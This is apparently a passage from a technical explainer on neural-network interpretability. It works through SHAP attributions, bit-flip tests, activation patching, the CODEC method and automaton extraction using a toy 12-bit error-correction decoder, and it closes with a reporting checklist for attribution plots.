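A 12-bit decoder has as many possible inputs as coalitions, 4,096, so the engineer can run the network once on each input and store the outputs. Those outputs are enough to calculate exact SHAP values for any set of background syndromes. Under the interventional rule, the results are:

| Background data | Flag | Early check | Late check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
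| All 10,000 syndromes | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| The 200 syndromes in which the flag fired | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The flag has the largest share of the attribution only with the full dataset. Its attribution is zero in the last row because the flag is on in every background syndrome.

If the engineer drew 100 background syndromes at random instead of using all 10,000, the flag's bar would typically vary by about 0.01 between draws. Sampling coalitions would add further variation. Retraining the decoder with a new random seed shows how much the bars differ between networks, so that variation should be reported separately.

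### Use: flip bits

Flipping bits in the plotted syndrome gives these outputs:

| Bits flipped | Output | Syndromes in the data with the resulting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 80 |
| Flag and spare flag | 0 | 400 |
| Flag only | 0 | 0 |
| Spare flag only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Late check | 0 | 80 |
| Early check | 0 | 20 |
| Both check bits | 0.9 | 20 |

Flipping the early check removes the entire output, although its bar is only 0.01. The bar is short because the check is usually silent in the background data too. Flipping both check bits has no effect, which suggests that the decoder responds to the check's net change rather than its timing.

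The two flags always agree in the data, so only flipping them together produces a realistic syndrome. Flipping them separately shows which one the network uses, which matters to an engineer worried about a faulty flag.

Adding a fault to a simulated experiment produces realistic changes more reliably than editing bits by hand. The simulation in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* inverts each measurement result with probability two-thirds of the physical error rate. Because the network receives changes in the checks, misreading a check in round one flips both of its bits, while misreading a flag flips only one bit.

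One syndrome can be enough to show that the network uses a bit, but not to show that it ignores one. For a 12-bit decoder, the engineer can compare all 2,048 pairs of inputs that differ only in the bit being tested. A 24-bit decoder has more than eight million such pairs per bit, so sampling is more practical.

As a negative control, the engineer can add a thirteenth bit with random values and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The bit's exact interventional SHAP value is zero, so a visible bar would suggest estimation error or a program that isn't applying the interventional rule to a fixed network. Such an error may have affected Kar and colleagues' disconnected pixels. DeepSHAP always passes this control because every path from the bit runs through a zero weight, but its values for the connected bits could still be wrong.

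### Informativeness: go back to the data

The engineer can measure how informative a bit is without using the decoder. Logical flips occur in 45% of syndromes where the flag fires and in none where it doesn't. The spare flag has exactly the same relation to the target, although the network doesn't use it. For the late check, the rates are 12% when it fires and 0.2% when it doesn't. For the early check, they are 4.1% and 0.8%.

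These rates understate the importance of the early check. When the flag and the late check have both fired, the chance of a logical flip is 90% if the early check is silent and zero if it has fired. Training new decoders without particular bits would reveal this. If each new decoder learned the best possible rule, the number of errors in 10,000 syndromes would be:

| Bits withheld | Errors |
|---|---|
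| None | 10 |
| Early check | 46 |
| Late check | 90 |
| Flag | 10 |
| Flag and spare flag | 90 |

A decoder that never predicted a flip would also make 90 errors. Withholding only the flag doesn't add errors, because a new decoder can use the spare. Retraining therefore measures how much information a bit adds to the others, while the flip rates measure how much it reveals by itself. The result can't show which flag the original decoder uses, and retraining benchmarks for heat maps have the same limitation.

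### Mechanism: find inputs where rival rules disagree

The engineer's rule is that the decoder predicts a flip when the flag and the late check both fire. A rival rule is that it does so when the flag fires and exactly one of the two check bits fires. When the flag has fired, the rules predict:

| Early check | Late check | Engineer's rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
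| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The rules disagree on only 40 of the 10,000 syndromes, so a test on randomly chosen data could easily miss the difference. Running the decoder on one of those 40 shows that the engineer's rule is wrong.

Gray (2026) used a similar approach in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* to test whether a network had learned parity. The network predicted the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's new value was the parity of three neighbouring cells. Gray gave it no direct feedback on one of the eight possible three-bit patterns, although mistakes on that pattern caused errors in later predictions that did receive feedback. Changing any one bit reverses the parity, so a network that copied the answer from the most similar patterns would get that pattern's answer wrong. The network succeeded in 47 of 60 longer training runs.

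This is strong evidence against copying from similar patterns, but it doesn't identify the steps the network used. Gray also fitted a formula with a term for every combination of the three bits. Its eight coefficients can match any eight outputs, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. The large interaction terms do show that the output isn't a sum of separate effects. Gray acknowledges that several internal circuits could compute the same function.

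### Replacing a hidden unit's value

Two versions of the 12-bit decoder show why the mechanism needs its own test. In design 1, a hidden unit h equals 1 if exactly one check bit fires and 0 otherwise. The network then combines it with the flag:

output = 0.9 × ReLU(flag + h − 1)

In design 2, no unit represents the check's net change. Instead, each of two units detects one complete pattern:

p = ReLU(flag + late − early − 1)

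q = ReLU(flag + early − late − 1)

output = 0.9 × (p + q)

The designs give the same output for all 4,096 inputs, so their exact SHAP values are also identical. To distinguish them, the engineer has to intervene on the hidden units. Researchers call the standard method activation patching, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as three runs of the network:

1. Run the decoder on a source input, here the syndrome with the flag and the early check, and record the value of one hidden unit.
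2. Run it on the input to explain, which has the flag and the late check, and record the output, 0.9.
3. Run it on the input to explain again, but replace the hidden unit's value with the one from the source. Let the later layers continue as usual and measure the new output.

In design 1, h is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays at 0.9. In design 2, replacing p changes h from 1 to 0, and the output falls to 0.

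The test can only distinguish the designs if they would give different outputs for the chosen source input. If both check bits fire in the source, replacing h or p reduces the output to 0, so the test can't tell the designs apart. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the same principle to compare possible algorithms in language models. One candidate algorithm computes a parity separately from the rest of the answer, so the expected result depends on whether the source and the original input have the same parity.

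One successful replacement is limited evidence. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the case for a mechanism is strong when restoring a hidden value restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. The book also recommends changing unrelated units as a control, and it lists replacing several related values together as a risk. In design 2, replacing both p and q leaves the output at 0.9, just as replacing h does in design 1, so the engineer could wrongly conclude that the network has a single signal for the net change.

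### Hidden states that never occur naturally

Replacing hidden values can also create states that no real input produces. In design 2, if the engineer replaces only q with its source value of 1, p and q are both 1 and the output is 1.8, which is impossible for a probability. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a computation that real inputs never use.

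In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify interventions that had produced the expected answer only because of the hidden pathways.

A hidden state's distance from natural states identified the misleading successes poorly. On a pronoun task, two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A better test limited later units to the values they take in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway caused unusual activity in individual units. When every unit stayed in its natural range and only the combination was unusual, the score on the three larger models fell to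 between 0.39 and 0.70. The output of 1.8 comes from a similar combination, since p and q can each be 1 on real inputs but are never both 1.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one restricted search method. In all of these models, the check could have missed unusual combinations of activity across units. For a 12-bit decoder, the engineer can record the hidden states for all 4,096 inputs and see whether an intervention creates a state that none of them produces.

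### CODEC and groups of hidden units

Large networks have too many hidden units to test every group. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, developed a method called CODEC to find promising groups. It works in four steps:

1. Choose one number to explain, such as the highest class score.
2. Use integrated gradients to calculate how much each hidden unit contributes to that number. For an image network, add up the contributions of each channel, a set of units that apply the same detector across the image.
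3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the contributions from many images. It represents each image's contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called modes.
4. Trace the main channels in a mode back to the pixels that affected the output through them.

Contributions can distinguish the two designs of the 12-bit decoder. With an all-zero reference, integrated gradients assigns 0.45 to h and 0.45 to the flag's signal in design 1, but the full 0.9 to p in design 2.

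Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images. The modes explained about 85% of the variation in the contributions. To test the modes, they found the ones most strongly correlated with each class and changed the channels with the largest weights in those modes. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on others. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows but not other classes. Across the classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels better than modes based on activity alone.

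The results were weaker for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Removing an entire attention or MLP layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%, because information could bypass the missing layer. In the later blocks, removing the channels whose activity was most closely associated with a class sometimes hurt other classes more than that class. This is good evidence that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its effect.

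CODEC adds information about which hidden units act together, which SHAP values for the inputs cannot provide. But its contributions are also attributions, and they depend on the chosen output, reference and path. The strongest causal evidence comes from removing and keeping channels. The main analysis used only positive contributions and ignored where in the image each one occurred. The researchers chose and tested the modes on images from the same set, so a test on new images would be more convincing. The comparison with activity-based modes is less affected, because both methods had this advantage.

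Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a model of the retina and found groups of model neurons that drove different output cells at different times. They treat these groups as hypotheses for experiments on real neurons.

### Recovering an algorithm for parity

Researchers can sometimes recover a complete algorithm from a simple network. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to report whether a sequence of bits contained an odd number of 1s. The network had 100 hidden units, and its training set contained every sequence of up to ten bits.

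The researchers recorded the network's hidden state after each sequence and treated identical states as one. They then noted which state followed when the network received another 0 or 1, and what output each state produced. The result is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The simplest automaton for parity has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

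Early in training, the extracted automaton was a branching tree with separate states for different sequences. Around the time the network fitted its training data, states began to merge until only a finite number remained. All 103,460 pairs of merged states agreed on every possible future output, which is necessary for merging to preserve the answers. The final automaton could still contain redundant states, so it was equivalent to the two-state version but not always identical.

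A network that follows the algorithm should work on sequences of any length, including those far longer than its training sequences. The researchers tested the trained network on sequences of up to 10,000 bits, and its error went to zero on these as well. SHAP values would give no information about the network's states, because they are equal for every bit of a parity. Researchers could try the same method on the Steane decoder, which is also recurrent, but this decoder has to track uncertain errors over several checks and might need many more states.

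Another approach is to read the rule from the weights. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) recovered logical formulas from the pattern of positive and negative weights in small networks, mostly with one hidden layer. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is positive only when both bits are 1, so it computes "x₁ and x₂". One network trained on a formula made of ORs joined by ANDs learned a representation closer to ANDs joined by ORs, so a network may use a different formula from the one that generated its data.

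A mechanism that passes every intervention test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the parity of two bits. They found 85 parts of the network that could each reproduce its answers on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons with perfect results under intervention, including some for each algorithm.

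Some of these explanations may be useful for different purposes, and a part that works alone may not drive the full network. But the result limits what the engineer can conclude about the 12-bit decoder. Replacing p can rule out design 1, but passing the same tests would not rule out every design except design 2. A claim about mechanism should name the alternatives that the tests excluded.

### What a published plot should state

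Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. It covers the question, the method and the evidence, and they present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. These items matter most for decoders, with sample entries for the 12-bit example:

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | This trained decoder; probability of a logical flip for one syndrome |
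| Features and display | Changes in checks, and flags, from two rounds; signed bars; all 12 bits shown |
| Background data | 10,000 simulated syndromes, with the noise settings |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Calculation and uncertainty | Exact, over 4,096 coalitions; otherwise the sample size, random seeds and standard errors |
| Evidence about the network | Outputs after flipping bits; result for the disconnected bit |
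| Known problems | Two flags always agree; the check bits interact; the early check rarely fires |

Another evidence item on the checklist is a list of the axioms that the method satisfies, which is less urgent for a small decoder if the value function and the calculation are clear. The other evidence items are sanity checks, such as randomising the network's weights, and measures of faithfulness and stability. For a bit-based decoder, the results of flipping bits directly are easier to interpret than many standard faithfulness scores.

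These details need little space. Sarpong and Commey complete all ten checklist items for a credit-risk model in one paragraph, including a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71). However, the checklist has no explicit item for which of the four readings is being claimed. A paper that presents a decoder plot should also state the claimed reading and the test that supports it.

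For a classifier, a paper should state whether the explained output is a logit, a probability or a difference between classes. For a reconstruction, it should identify the output pixel or explain how many pixels were combined into one map, and state whether any random noise stayed fixed. A plot of correlations between SHAP values should appear beside the correlations between the bits themselves.
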